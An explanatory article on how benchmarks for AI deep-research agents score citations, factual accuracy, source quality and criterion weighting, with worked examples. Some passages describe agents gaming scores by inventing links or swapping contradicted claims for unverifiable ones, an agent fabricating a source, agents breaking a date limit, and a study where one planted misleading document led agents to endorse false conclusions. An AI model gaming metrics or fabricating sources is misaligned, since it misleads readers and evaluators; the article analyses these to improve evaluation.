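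Suppose two reports each contain 100 checkable claims. Report A cites a page for 20 of them, and the page supports the claim in 18 cases. Report B cites a page for 80, and the page supports the claim in 56 cases. Each cited claim has one working link, and no page supports only part of a claim.

| Measure | Report A | Report B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (FACT) | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 56 ÷ 80 = 70% | A |
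| Effective citations (FACT) | 18 | 56 | B |
| Claim attribution (DREAM) | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 | B |
| Citation faithfulness (DREAM) | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 56 ÷ 80 = 0.70 | A |
| Citation Integrity (DREAM) | 0.33 | 0.75 | B |

Nearly all of report A's links support the claims they are attached to (only two don't), but 80 of its claims have no link. Report B has three times as many supported claims, but 24 of its links don't support what it states. B is probably better for a reader who plans to check the important claims anyway, because it offers more places to start. A reader who will take the links on trust is safer with A, as long as they treat its uncited claims with caution.

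Multiplying coverage by support gives the share of all checkable claims that have a supporting citation, which is 18% for A and 56% for B. This share is easier to interpret than the harmonic mean.

The harmonic mean also treats a missing citation and a wrong one as equally bad. A report that cites 50 of its 100 claims, all correctly, scores 0.67, and so does one that cites all 100 but gets only 50 right. Wrong citations are more misleading, though, because readers can see that an uncited claim needs checking, while a wrongly cited one looks supported.

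The results that Du and colleagues collected in April 2025 show the same reversal: Perplexity's agent led Gemini's on accuracy (90.24% against 81.44%) but had far fewer effective citations (31.26 against 111.21). These results can't show whether Gemini cited a larger share of its claims or just wrote more. Length could explain much of the gap. In the reports that Fan and colleagues collected in 2025 for a different benchmark, Gemini's were about seven times as long as Perplexity's. If the ratio was similar here, Perplexity had the higher number of effective citations per page.

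Accuracy and quantity don't always conflict. In the same evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool had a citation accuracy of 93.68% and 32.48 effective citations, slightly ahead of Perplexity's agent on both.

The number of supported claims also depends on the task and on how the benchmark counts. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on surveying academic literature in July 2025. OpenAI's reports averaged 88.2 cited statements, of which 78.87% matched their source, and Gemini's averaged 96.2, of which 72.94% matched. Both agents therefore averaged roughly 70 supported statements per report. On DeepResearch Bench a few months earlier, Gemini's agent had almost three times as many supported statements as OpenAI's.

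A combined score can also hide what needs fixing. Ben Avraham and colleagues gave three open-source agents Citation Integrity scores of 15.92, 4.78 and 1.03 out of 100. LangChain's agent, which scored highest, cited more often than the other two, but its sources frequently didn't support its claims. The other two rarely cited anything. A developer could improve those two by making them keep track of where each fact came from, but LangChain's agent needs to check its claims against the pages it already cites.

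### Scoring choices that change the result

Some citations are only partly right. Li and colleagues describe a report from OpenAI's agent that credited "Kulkarni et al." with a way of training models to write database queries. The cited paper describes such a method, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. A judge limited to yes or no has to decide whether the method or the name matters more, while DREAM's judge can rate the citation as partial support and give it half a point.

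The effect on the score can be large. Suppose report B has 80 cited claims, of which 56 have full support, 12 have partial support, 8 have none and 4 have links that don't open.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Citation support |
|---|---|---|
| Only full support counts, and dead links fail | 56 ÷ 80 | 70% |
| Only full support counts, and dead links are left out | 56 ÷ 76 | 74% |
| Partial support earns half, and dead links are left out | 62 ÷ 76 | 82% |

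The 12-point range comes entirely from the rules, so citation scores from two benchmarks are hard to compare even when both are called accuracy.

Leaving out dead links can also let an agent gain points by inventing links. DREAM's attribution score counts a claim as cited if it has a link, and its faithfulness score ignores links that the judge labels unverifiable. If the judge gives that label to pages that don't exist, adding made-up links to report B's 20 uncited claims in the original example would raise its attribution to 1.00, leave its faithfulness at 0.70 and lift its Citation Integrity from 0.75 to 0.82.

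Agents can invent links. Li and colleagues found that a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with a search tool, cited a nonexistent ResearchGate page when describing a camera system for counting bus passengers. ReportBench counts an invented link as a mismatch, so agents aren't rewarded for inventing sources. But a download can also fail because a real page has moved or blocks automated tools. Han and colleagues separately measure the share of sources that their tool could fetch. This seems the best approach, since an evaluator who sees a low figure knows to open the failed links by hand. In describing FACT, Du and colleagues don't specify which of its two verdicts a dead link receives.

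Repeated citations mainly affect measures of quantity. Because FACT removes duplicates only when they cite the same page, an agent that cites three different pages for one vacancy figure can earn three effective citations. The extra pages may help confirm the figure, but they add no information to the report. DEER also rewards quantity, but its formulas reach their maximum at 91 supporting citations and 37 supporting references.

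FACT gives a report without any citations an accuracy of zero for that task. This stops an agent from protecting its average by citing sources only where they are likely to be right, but it also makes the average ambiguous. An agent that scores 90% on 90 tasks and cites nothing on the other ten averages 81%, the same as an agent that cites sources on every task with 81% accuracy. FACT also weights tasks equally, however many citations each report contains. If one report has two correct citations out of two and another has 50 out of 100, the average is 75%, although only 51% of the citations are correct.

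Finally, a sentence can contain several claims, and Patel and colleagues measure support for them in two ways. Citation precision counts a source as correct if it supports at least one claim in the sentence, while claim coverage requires the cited sources to support every claim. OpenAI's agent scored higher than STORM, an open-source system, on citation precision (39.9% against 23.8%) but much lower on claim coverage (13.8% against 58.6%), so which agent is better at citing its sources depends on the measure.

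### Rating the website

A report can pass all these checks even if it cites only anonymous blogs. Ben Avraham and colleagues address this with a score called Domain Authoritativeness. They list each cited site once by its main web address, such as nature.com. A judge model then rates each site's general reputation from 1 to 10, considering its editorial standards, its record and the institution behind it.

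| Rating | Description | Typical sites |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Definitive authority | Government agencies, leading academic institutions |
| 7–8 | High authority | Established news organisations |
| 4–6 | Moderate authority | General commercial sites |
| 1–3 | Low authority | Social media, unverified blogs |

The report's score is the average rating divided by 10. This is a simple way to find reports that rely on social media, and it works on any subject. But because each site counts once, the score doesn't reflect how much the report relies on it. If a report cites one page from a leading journal's site (rated 9) and 30 from a forum (rated 2), it scores 0.55, even though nearly all its evidence comes from the forum.

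A site's reputation can also be a poor guide to a particular page. In the remote-work example, the property broker collected the vacancy data. Its site is commercial and would probably get a 5, while a newspaper that repeats the figure would get a 7 or 8. An agent could raise its score by citing the newspaper, even though the broker's review is more likely to explain how the broker measured vacancy. A single rating for the whole site also can't show that the broker's count of empty floors deserves more trust than its forecast of a recovery, given that the broker earns money when companies rent offices.

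Government sites have a similar problem. They are usually the best source for a law or an official statistic, but in a dispute between two countries each government's account is only one side. The rating also doesn't account for a page's age or whether a respected site has any expertise in the subject.

In DEER, Han and colleagues measure reliability as the share of references used that are both reliable and support the claims attached to them. An agent therefore gains nothing on this measure by citing an article in a famous journal for something the article doesn't contain.

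DEER also measures diversity, or how evenly a report spreads its citations over its sources. The calculation comes from economics, where the Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows how far a few companies dominate a market:

1. Divide the number of citations to each source by the total number of citations, which gives each source's share.
2. Square the shares and add them up to get the index, H.
3. With N sources, the score is 10 × (1 − (H − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)).

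If a report with 20 citations to four sources cites each source five times, H is 0.25 and the score is 10. If it cites one source 17 times and the others once each, H is 0.73 and the score is 3.6. The low score is a useful warning that the report is mostly a summary of one document.

A high score is less informative because it shows only that the report cited its sources evenly, not that the sources are independent. A report that cited four news sites equally often would score 10 even if all four had rewritten the same press release. A report that cited only two sources, ten times each, would also score 10, although DEER scores the number of references separately. The deep research systems that Han and colleagues tested did badly on that separate score, which suggests that they tended to rely on few sources.

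### Comparing sources with an expert's choice

Other benchmarks have experts choose good sources for each task and then check whether the agent found them. *DR. BENCH* (2025) does this for 214 tasks. Its experts list pages that are official, stable and contain the original information needed for an answer, and they exclude forums and blogs. An agent gets credit for citing a listed page and less credit for citing another page on the same site. The credit becomes a small multiplier on the report's total score:

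Multiplier = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × exact matches ÷ listed pages + 0.3 × other pages on the same sites ÷ (pages cited + 1))

Suppose the experts list five pages and the agent cites 19, of which two are exact matches and three are other pages on the listed sites. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.15), or 1.065, and its theoretical maximum is 1.2. All 13 systems in the 2025 evaluation averaged less than 1.065, ranging from 1.003 for GPT-4.1 to 1.038 for GPT-5 with a search tool.

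Those figures show that the agents rarely cited the pages the experts had in mind, but the pages they did cite may still have been reliable. Many facts appear on several trustworthy sites, and an agent that finds the same statistic in a different official publication may get no credit. Partial credit for other pages on the same site reduces this problem, but it also rewards irrelevant pages, since the matching doesn't check their content. Links also expire, so *DR. BENCH* plans to check them regularly, for example every three months.

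ReportBench takes its reference lists from published literature surveys, so experts don't have to compile them. Li and colleagues took 100 peer-reviewed surveys and, for each one, had a model write a request that the survey would answer. Agents could use only papers published before a cutoff date based on the survey's last update. In early trials, some ignored that limit and found the survey itself, so the team added an instruction not to cite it. ReportBench compares the titles of the papers an agent cites with the survey's own references. Precision is the share of the agent's references that appear in the survey, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the agent found.

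| Agent, July 2025 | References per report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.89 | 38.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.42 | 14.5% | 3.6% |

Recall is low because the surveys have 153 references on average, so a report with ten references could match at most about 7% of them. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure for this reason. Precision is more useful here. By a rough calculation, about four of OpenAI's ten references appeared in the survey, compared with about five of Gemini's 32.

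The other references weren't necessarily poor. Surveys leave out good papers for reasons of space or taste, and an agent might cite a different paper that makes the same point. The comparison also works only for subjects that have an academic survey. A report on office rents needs market data and city statistics, and no published reference list would cover those.

Patel and colleagues try to allow for references that could be swapped for others. A model reads the human-written section and marks which papers any good version would have to cite. OpenAI's agent, the best-performing existing system they tested, found 18.7% of these essential papers. However, the list of essential papers is uncertain. When researchers labelled references by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 65.9% of the time, and the model marked only about half of the papers they considered important.

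Patel and colleagues also estimate a source's standing from how often other papers cite it. They divide the median citation count of the agent's sources by the median for the human-written section and cap the result at 1. OpenAI's agent scored 0.124, and every other system scored below 0.03. The systems could search only one preprint archive, which may have prevented them from finding some well-known work.

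A few famous papers distort the average citation count, so the median is used instead. References in the human-written sections had 478 citations on average but a median of only 31. Even the median varies widely from one human-written section to another, so the same set of sources could score well on one task and badly on another. Citation counts also favour older work, because a paper from last month has had almost no time to collect citations, even if its results make the older papers obsolete.

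## Judging whether the claims are true

A claim can match its cited page and still be false, because the page may be wrong or out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues used several claims like this to test DREAM. One is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, with a link to a 2019 study that gives this figure. In more recent data, illicit activity is less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume.

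Whether a benchmark would call the 46% claim factual depends on how its designers define "factual". Suppose a report makes the claim once, in the present tense, and cites the study, but an expert's rubric item requires the recent figure.

| Meaning of "factual" | Where it appears | Result for the 46% claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report doesn't contradict itself | Factual and logical consistency in LiveResearchBench | Pass | The report gives no other figure |
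| The cited page supports the claim | Factuality in DeepResearch-ReportEval | Pass | The study contains the figure |
| The claim matches an expert's facts | Factual accuracy in DRACO | Fail | The expert's item requires the recent figure |
| The claim holds against outside evidence | Factuality in DREAM | Fail | Recent data contradict it |

Conversely, a true claim can pass the last two tests and fail the first two. This happens if a report correctly gives the recent figure but links it to an unrelated page and then repeats the 46% in its summary.

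Small changes in wording can affect whether a claim is true, too. "In 2019, researchers estimated that 46% of bitcoin transactions were illegal" would be true, but a checker that drops the date when it extracts the claim could mark it as false. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since one is a share of bitcoin transactions and the other a share of the volume of all cryptocurrencies.

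A criterion's name doesn't reliably show which meaning applies. LiveResearchBench's "factual and logical consistency" doesn't cover factual accuracy. The closest of its other five criteria is citation accuracy, so Wang and colleagues have no criterion for whether a claim and its source are both wrong.

Fan and colleagues use "factuality" to mean how well cited sources support a report's claims. Their judge scores each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. They report the average score and the share of pairs with full support. A report with eight fully supported pairs and two partially supported pairs averages 0.8, and so does a report with nine fully supported pairs and one unsupported pair. The second report has the higher share of full support (90% against 80%), even though only it has an unsupported pair.

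Comparing claims with an expert's facts avoids relying on the report's own sources, but it covers only the facts the expert listed, and experts make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct labels were already known, and the specialists, working unassisted, got only 60.8% right. The team therefore keeps its benchmark's labels open to revision. When an automated checker disagrees with a label, it submits evidence and an auditor settles the dispute.

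That result is more worrying for benchmarks that ask experts to check an agent's claims than for DRACO, where experts choose the facts a report must include. Experts probably find it harder to judge an unfamiliar claim than to write down a fact they already know.

### Checking claims against the web

DREAM's Factuality score ignores the report's citations and looks for new evidence:

1. A language model picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the research question. It receives today's date so that it can interpret phrases such as "current status".
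2. The model writes several neutral searches for each claim. If the report states that inflation dropped to 2%, the model searches for the current inflation rate, because a search that includes the answer tends to find pages that agree with it.
3. The model goes through the results twice, looking first for passages that confirm the claim and then for passages that contradict it.
4. A judge model reads both sets of passages and labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

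The formula is similar to the one for citation faithfulness:

Factuality = (supported + half of partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

Unverifiable claims don't appear in the formula, which can change the score a great deal. Take three invented reports with 30 claims each:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Partially supported | 6 | 4 | 0 |
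| Contradicted | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Unverifiable | 0 | 10 | 27 |
| DREAM's Factuality | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
| Same points divided by all 30 claims | 70% | 47% | 10% |

Report C gets a perfect score based on three claims. Report B ties with A, although the judge couldn't determine whether a third of B's claims were true. If B's agent replaced its four contradicted claims with four that were too vague or obscure to check, its score would rise to 14 ÷ 16, or 87.5%, without any more true claims. An agent trained on this score might well learn to do that.

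But counting unverifiable claims as failures would also be unfair, because a claim may be true even if the evaluator can't find the evidence for it, such as a good study behind a paywall. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) offers a better solution, although it measures whether the evidence attached to a claim supports it, not whether the claim is true. Its main score is the share of evaluated claims that are fully supported. It also reports assessment coverage, the share of claims with evidence that the evaluator could open and assess. If DREAM used the same approach, B would score 40%, with a note that the judge could settle 67% of its claims, so readers would know that the low score comes partly from missing evidence.

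The limit of 30 claims also means that DREAM checks long reports less thoroughly. OpenAI's reports in ReportBench averaged about 127 factual statements, cited and uncited, so 30 would be less than a quarter of them. Choosing the most important claims is sensible, but a wrong number in a minor table could easily be missed.

The outside evidence also isn't always independent of the report. The searches can return the same page that misled the agent, or news sites that copied it. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the search tool may bias the results and that searching makes evaluation slower and more expensive.

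*CompareDR* saves money by checking only a few claims. The judge first scores the report without web access. For each rubric item, it can then request one narrow fact check, but only if the answer could change the score. It must quote the exact passage and identify the uncertain fact. For some items that depend on evidence, the instructions require one representative check even if the judge finds nothing uncertain.

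That requirement helps because a judge is unlikely to question a false claim that it accepts as true. But one check per item leaves most claims untested, and under the instructions, the judge should not lower a score just because a claim is unverified. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of truth than a similar score from DREAM, at least when DREAM's judge could settle most of the claims.

### A test with false claims and matching sources

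To compare DREAM with FACT's citation check, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim with a reliable source and a false claim with a source that supports it. They assembled batches of 15 claims, gradually replacing true ones with false ones, and ran both methods on each batch.

FACT's citation accuracy stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false, while DREAM's score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

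The first result was predictable without an experiment. The researchers chose pages that supported the claims, so FACT was going to miss these errors, and only a mistake by its judge could have lowered the score.

DREAM's result is more informative, since its judge could have failed to find the contradicting evidence or accepted the misleading sources. But many of the false claims are famous myths, such as that the moon landings were staged or that people use only 10% of their brains. A language model could reject most of these from memory. The researchers didn't compare DREAM with a judge that had no web access, so the test doesn't show how much the searches helped.

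Errors in real reports are often duller, such as last year's vacancy rate or a figure for the wrong city. The bitcoin claim and an outdated rule about changing a car's oil every 3,000 miles are more like these errors. A few of the other claims, such as that warming "may not be as catastrophic as models predict", are so hedged that it's debatable whether they're false.

The researchers also fed the claims directly into both pipelines. This tests the fact-checking step alone, so it doesn't show whether DREAM would have picked out the same false claims from a long report.

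Rating the cited websites wouldn't have caught all the false claims either. The false claim that cracking knuckles can lead to arthritis links to the US National Institutes of Health's domain, which would probably get a high rating for authority.

Agents can adopt false claims from sources that look credible. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single misleading document into the research of three agents, two of which they ran with three different language models. The average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion, rather than merely mentioning it, rose from 0% without the document to 54.7% with it.

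When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to verify the documents separately, the models consistently recognised them as misleading. The agents therefore seem to fail at least partly because they don't check what they read during a long task. Defences applied before and after an agent's research reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The experiment measures how agents respond once they have a misleading document, not how often they encounter one on the open web.

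On real reports, DREAM's Factuality scores rank the three open-source agents very differently than its Citation Integrity scores do. Both scores are out of 100 and combine three sets of tasks.

| Agent | Citation Integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.92 | 44.64 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.78 | 58.15 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.03 | 55.09 |

LangChain's agent was the best at citing its sources but had the lowest score for truth, so a buyer can't use one score as a substitute for the other. This doesn't suggest that citing more makes reports less accurate, because the comparison covered only three agents, each running on a different model.

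A report would get a Factuality score of 50 if the evidence partly supported every claim and contradicted none, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the claims were false. To tell mixed evidence from error, a reader needs to know how many claims received each label.

### Claims without a citation

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for failing to verify facts reliably when citations are missing. DEER and ReportBench both try to verify uncited claims, but only ReportBench searches for new evidence.

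In DEER, Han and colleagues have a model extract claims from the whole report and sort them into six types:

| Type | Kind of claim | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | It has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Its source appears nearby | Yes |
| C | Its source appears in an earlier part of the report | Yes |
| D | It repeats or summarises the report's own content | No |
| E | It needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge | No |
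| F | It needs a source, but the report doesn't give one | No |

In DEER's example, a report on solar power cites a source for laboratory efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence explains that the increase comes from layering different materials. It has no citation of its own, so DEER checks it against the source cited in the sentence before. The report later adds that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing in the report supports this, so it is type F and DEER doesn't check it.

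A buyer would most want someone to check the hurricane claim. Missing sources can lower DEER's separate score for evidence coverage, but an unsourced claim affects that score the same way whether it is true or false.

DEER's "Claim Factuality" score is the share of checked claims that pass. DEER checks claims only against the pages that the report cites, so the 46% bitcoin claim would pass. The score therefore measures citation support, but it also covers sentences without citations.

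This also affects how to read scores for models without web access. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.27 out of 10 for information integrity when it reasoned without searching and 6.92 when it could search. That dimension covers Claim Factuality and the quality and variety of the sources. A model that can't search has few real pages to cite, so the low score mostly shows that its reports were hard to verify. They may also have contained more false claims, but DEER's scores can't show whether they did.

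Separating checkable claims from the rest also introduces errors. Han and colleagues had people label 728 claims in two reports, then tested several models on the same text. The setup they chose found 91% of the claims and scored 79 out of 100 at picking out the checkable ones, on a measure that counts both missed claims and false alarms. The checker therefore never receives some checkable claims and receives some that aren't checkable.

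ReportBench handles uncited claims separately. Li and colleagues have a model extract factual statements without citations and remove common knowledge and anything that the report's references already support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each search the web and judge every remaining statement three times. The majority of the six verdicts decides whether the statement counts as correct, and the share of votes measures confidence.

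The results below come from reports that the team collected in July 2025. The last four systems are ordinary language models with search tools.

| System | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 38.9 | 95.83% | 78.87% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 49.6 | 92.21% | 72.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | 98.52% | 44.88% |
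| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.35 | 96.08% | 59.24% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.51 | 82.22% | 31.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.07 | 92.64% | 73.67% |

OpenAI's agent averaged fewer than two incorrect uncited statements per report, and Gemini's about four. Far more cited statements didn't match their sources, roughly 19 per report for OpenAI's agent and 26 for Gemini's. These counts don't show that uncited statements are more trustworthy, because a statement can fail the citation check and still be true, and agents may leave out citations mainly for widely known facts.

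The two highest scores for uncited statements went to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also acted as the judges. They may have accepted mistakes they would make themselves. But Google's research agent came fifth out of six, which is some evidence against a general bias towards Google's products. Six votes from two closely related models are also less reassuring than six independent judgments, because both models can make the same factual error or find the same bad page. Adding a judge from another company would help more than running the same two again.

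A buyer can learn almost nothing about which products are more truthful by comparing ReportBench's scores of over 90% with DREAM's scores of 45 to 58, because the two benchmarks test different agents and measure different things. ReportBench measures the share of uncited statements in academic surveys that judges accept as correct. DREAM scores the 30 most important claims, with or without citations, and gives only half a point when the evidence is mixed.

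### Claims that mislead without being false

Agents can also leave out evidence that would change what a reader concludes. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) scores this from 1 to 5, according to how much someone would have to change the claim to make it fair:

| Score | Repair needed | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The claim leaves out only details that don't change its meaning |
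| 2 | Add a detail | A minor condition or exception is missing |
| 3 | Revise the claim | An important condition is missing, so the claim is too broad or too certain |
| 4 | Recast the conclusion | The claim is clear-cut, but the evidence requires a much narrower or mixed conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the claim | Adding conditions can't make the main message fair |

Suppose a report states that working from home raises productivity and cites a study that found this. If the gain is well established but applies only to experienced staff, the claim probably scores 3, because adding "for experienced staff" would fix it. If several equally good studies found that productivity fell, the claim scores 4. A citation check would pass the claim in both cases, because the cited study supports it.

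DREAM is more likely to detect the problem because it searches for opposing evidence. But its "partially supported" label covers both small differences in detail and mixed evidence. A claim with a minor inaccuracy and one that ignores half the research could each get half a point, although the second could lead to a much worse decision.

A judge without web access is unlikely to find this kind of omission. *RubricAtlas* has general rules on factual and citation accuracy and on how a report treats important conflicts and uncertainties. Under the accuracy rule, the judges can catch only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge. One of the two judges flagged the treatment of conflicts on 2.1% of questions. The agents may have handled conflicts well, but the rate could also be low because a judge can't object to the absence of a study it has never seen.

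Someone checking a report by hand can use neutral searches, as DREAM does. For the productivity claim, they would search for how working from home affects productivity, instead of for evidence that it helps, and read at least one study that disagrees with the report.

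## Weighting the criteria and avoiding double counting

Take two reports on the same question, with these invented marks out of 10:

| | Coverage | Depth | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Report B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, A's total is (0.3 × 9) + (0.4 × 8) + (0.2 × 8) + (0.1 × 5) = 8.0, and B's is 7.4. With equal weights, B scores higher than A, 7.75 to 7.5.

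Both sets of weights are reasonable. An analyst who will rewrite the text anyway might give readability 10%, while someone who wants to forward the report to a client might give it 25%. If the other three criteria keep their proportions, B overtakes A once readability counts for more than about 22%. It is safer to settle the weights before seeing the marks, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose the winner.

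Changing the weight of instruction following can't change which report ranks higher, because both reports scored 8 on it. A criterion affects a ranking only to the extent that the reports' scores on it differ, so a criterion with a large stated weight may have almost no effect.

### How benchmarks calculate the total

| Benchmark or method | Who sets the weights | How the parts combine | Role of citations in the total |
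|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | The judge model, for each task | Weighted average, then comparison with a reference report | None |
| ResearchRubrics | The people who write the items | Points earned ÷ points available | Some items |
| DRACO | Experts, item by item | Points earned ÷ points available, never below zero | About a tenth |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Nobody; all four measures count equally | Plain average | Half |
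| Dr. Bench | The designers, once for all tasks | Multiplication | Some items, and a bonus of up to 20% |

RACE applies weights at two levels. For each task, the judge model proposes weights for the four criteria several times, and Du and colleagues average the proposals. Within each criterion, the weights of the items add up to 1. If coverage has a weight of 0.30 and an item on office vacancies has 0.20 of coverage, that item counts for 6% of the report's mark. The judge marks the reference report on the same items, and the final score is:

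Score = 100 × report's mark ÷ (report's mark + reference report's mark)

A report that earns 7 out of 10 against a reference that earns 8 scores 7 ÷ (7 + 8), or 46.7 out of 100. Equal marks give 50. A reader can undo the compression by dividing the score by 100 minus the score. In this example, 46.7 ÷ 53.3 is about 0.875, so the report earned seven-eighths as many points as the reference.

The formula also limits how high a report can score. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report gets only 55.6, so a leaderboard score in the mid-50s may be close to the maximum, depending on how strictly the judge marks the reference.

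RACE's total leaves out citations, which FACT scores separately. A plain average of the two scores would rank systems mostly by citation accuracy, because the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested in 2025 ranged over about 20 points on RACE's overall quality but 55 on FACT's citation accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool would move from fourth on quality to first on the average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move from last to seventh. Anyone who combines two scores should first check how widely each one varies.

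Sharma and colleagues give each item in ResearchRubrics a weight between −5 and 5. Items with a weight of 4 or 5 are mandatory, and negative weights are penalties. The score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose a task has five items, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A report that fails only the 5-point item scores 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, and so does one that fails the 3-point and 2-point items. By the benchmark's definitions, the first report is fundamentally flawed, while the second only lacks features of a strong answer. Penalties can also have little effect. If a report earns 60 of 70 available points and then makes one error of the worst kind, such as giving harmful advice, its score falls from 86% to 79%.

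*DRACO* allows much larger penalties. Its experts weight every item separately, so no criterion has a fixed weight. The last column below is calculated from the average number of items that earn points.

| DRACO criterion | Range of item weights | Items per task that earn points | Share of those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | −500 to +20 | 20.1 | 57% |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | −100 to +10 | 7.5 | 21% |
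| Presentation quality | −50 to +20 | 3.8 | 11% |
| Citation quality | −150 to +10 | 3.9 | 11% |

The ranges don't show each criterion's average weight, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. Using the shares in the last column as weights reproduces the overall scores of all seven systems to within one point. Somewhat different weights would fit almost as well, because most systems have similar scores for accuracy, depth and citations. Still, factual accuracy probably accounts for roughly half of the total and presentation for about a tenth.

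A penalty of −500, which experts reserve for dangerous medical recommendations, works almost like a veto. If a report earns 180 of a task's 200 points but includes one such recommendation, its raw score is −320 and its final score is zero.

DRACO also reports an unweighted pass rate, which counts every item equally and treats an avoided error as a pass, so a blank page would pass about a tenth of the items. Weighting doesn't change the overall ranking of the seven systems, but it does change their ranking in medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 64.4% of the medical items, fewer than Google's agent (65.8%) and OpenAI's o3 agent (67.3%), but its weighted score of 65.9% was higher than theirs (58.8% and 65.0%). OpenAI's o4-mini agent fell from 58.4% unweighted to 44.2% weighted. Heavy penalties for bad medical advice probably explain these changes, although a few tasks could account for differences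 of this size.

ScholarQA-CS2 takes a plain average of four measures. Two of them are about citations, so citations make up half of the total. An evaluator who splits one criterion into two measures can double its weight without meaning to.

*DR. BENCH* multiplies its parts:

Score = 100 × quality × topical focus × source multiplier

Quality is the average of the scores on two checklists, one that experts wrote for the task and one with 48 general items for any report. Topical focus depends on ten keywords that experts chose for each task. Five are core terms that a report should use repeatedly, and five are signs that it has strayed off topic, such as "motorcycles" in a report on electric vehicles. The source multiplier is higher when an agent cites the pages that experts selected.

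When a benchmark multiplies its component scores, a low score on one reduces the credit for the others. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score of 13 systems, at 0.67, but came fourth overall because its focus score was 0.47, compared with about 0.52 for each of the three systems ahead of it. Its lower focus score may reflect the length of its reports rather than any straying from the subject, since a short report has less room to repeat each core term often enough for full marks. Kimi-K2 used about 2,100 tokens per task, while Qwen's winning agent used about 9,300. The source multiplier hardly affected the ranking, and GPT-5 came eighth despite having the highest average multiplier.

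### Whether RACE's criteria are separate

Du and colleagues call RACE's four criteria "orthogonal". This could mean only that each criterion has its own definition, or it could have its statistical meaning, that the scores are uncorrelated, so a high score on one criterion doesn't help predict the others. The results table for the 16 systems can be used to test whether the scores are uncorrelated.

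A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. Calculated from the systems' average scores, the correlations with coverage are:

| Criterion | Correlation with coverage |
|---|---|
| Depth | 0.99 |
| Instruction following | 0.92 |
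| Readability | 0.82 |
| Citation accuracy, from FACT | −0.21 |

RACE's criteria are strongly correlated. The correlations among depth, instruction following and readability are between 0.83 and 0.93. Depth scores range over almost 28 points, yet a system's depth score can be predicted from its coverage score alone with a typical error of about one point.

Citation accuracy adds much more new information, but RACE's total leaves it out. With only 16 systems, a correlation as small as −0.21 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that better reports have worse citations.

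The calculation uses averages over 100 tasks, which smooth out the strengths and weaknesses of individual reports. It also mixes very weak systems with very strong ones, which tends to raise correlations. Systems with similar overall scores can still differ on individual criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok's agent and two Perplexity models all scored between 40.2 and 40.7 overall. Of the four, Claude scored highest on coverage and lowest on readability, where it was at least 2.6 points behind the others.

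Across seven systems, scores on DRACO's four criteria correlate with each other at 0.86 to 0.96. DRACO's citation score rises with the other three, unlike FACT's citation accuracy. This may be because DRACO rewards finding and citing primary sources, which also helps with accuracy and depth, whereas an agent can do well on citation accuracy by making a few claims that are easy to support.

High correlations make the choice of weights less important, because a system that leads on one criterion usually leads on the others. Replacing RACE's weights with a plain average of the four criteria changes the order of only three of the 120 pairs among the 16 systems. Two of those pairs were only 0.02 points apart under RACE's weights.

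Du and colleagues also tested the weights against human opinion. They had experts score reports from four agents on 50 Chinese tasks, then measured how often RACE and the experts preferred the same report in a pair. Agreement was 71.33% with the weights and 71.11% without them. Four reports make six pairs, so with 50 tasks and three experts there were probably 900 comparisons, and the weights increased the number of agreements by only two.

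Removing only the item weights gave 70.67% agreement, and removing only the criterion weights gave 70.89%. Both are lower than the result of removing all the weights, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise. Replacing the task-specific items with fixed ones lowered agreement further, to 68.33%. Choosing items to suit the task therefore seems to help more than adjusting their weights.

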